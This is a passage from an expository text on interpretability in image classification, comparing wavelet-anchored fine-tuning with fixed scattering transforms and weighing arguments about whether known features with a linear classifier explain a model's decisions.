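Anchored fine-tuning improves on the fixed transform by 3 to 9 points, so moving the weights slightly already helps a good deal. Removing the penalty adds another 1 to 7 points. The penalty lowers accuracy most on MINC-2500, the dataset that least resembles textures, where the fixed transform suits the task least. It reduces overfitting there, shrinking the gap between training and test accuracy from 20 points to 3, but not enough to make up for the lost flexibility.

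Starting from wavelets helps most when training images are scarce. With one training image per class on SuroTex, the anchored network scores 58.9%, the randomly initialized network 49.0%, and the fixed transform 34.7%. On EuroSAT, with eight or nine images per class, they score 62.8%, 45.4% and 27.8%, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the trained filters were still wavelets. A wavelet's values must sum to zero, and the typical fine-tuned filter comes close to this, while filters trained from a random start do not. They also fitted the closest Morlet wavelet to each filter. Fine-tuned filters match their fitted wavelets better than randomly started filters do, even when both have moved equally far during training. With the strongest penalty, the direction, frequency and width of the fitted wavelets hardly change. Without the penalty, they change considerably on every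 dataset except EuroSAT, and the sums of the worst filters move further from zero as the training set grows.

This is better evidence than there is for most claims of interpretability, because the researchers state what they expect of the filters and then measure it. But a filter can keep the shape of a wavelet while its role in the network changes. The tests do not show what the newly learned mixtures of channels detect, or why the linear classifier weights a combination of them heavily for "wood" and lightly for "leather".

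### Known features, unexplained weights

The same distinction applies to a classifier with completely fixed features. Its scattering transform is specifically interpretable, while its linear classifier is only generically so. The description "it adds up weighted features" is true of any possible weights, not just the 155,520 that were fitted to the labels during training.

Defenders of fixed features can reply that this is still a considerable gain. The unexplained part is a single linear step, the best understood kind of model in statistics. Mathematicians can analyse everything before it, and the usual training method has one solution that anyone with the data can reproduce. In a deep network, training adjusts every layer, and the meaning of each layer depends on the others. With the scattering formula, an engineer can work out much of how a classifier responds to small shifts of the camera.

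The objection is that people mostly ask other questions about a decision. A patient who wants to contest a diagnosis needs a reason that could be wrong, such as "the edge of the mole is irregular". Lipton argues that an explanation supports such a challenge only if it gives clear reasoning based on testable claims and offers a way to change the decision if a claim is false. An expert could verify every entry in an exact list of 15,552 weighted wavelet averages, but the patient would find nothing in it to dispute.

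Lipton suggests that deep networks can be easier to interpret than linear models. Deep networks usually start from raw or lightly processed data, which people can understand, and the features they learn can be displayed or described in words. Linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to reach similar accuracy. The advantage is smaller for photographs because a single pixel means very little, but a saliency map or a written description can still refer to parts of the picture that a person recognises.

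Knowing a classifier's formula doesn't explain why it works. No theorem about scattering proves that the features of cats will be separated from those of dogs. Saito and Weber began their search because they could not explain why scattering followed by logistic regression was so accurate, despite knowing every step of the calculation. In Creel's terms, they knew the algorithms that compute the features and train the classifier, but lacked functional transparency about the rule that training produced.
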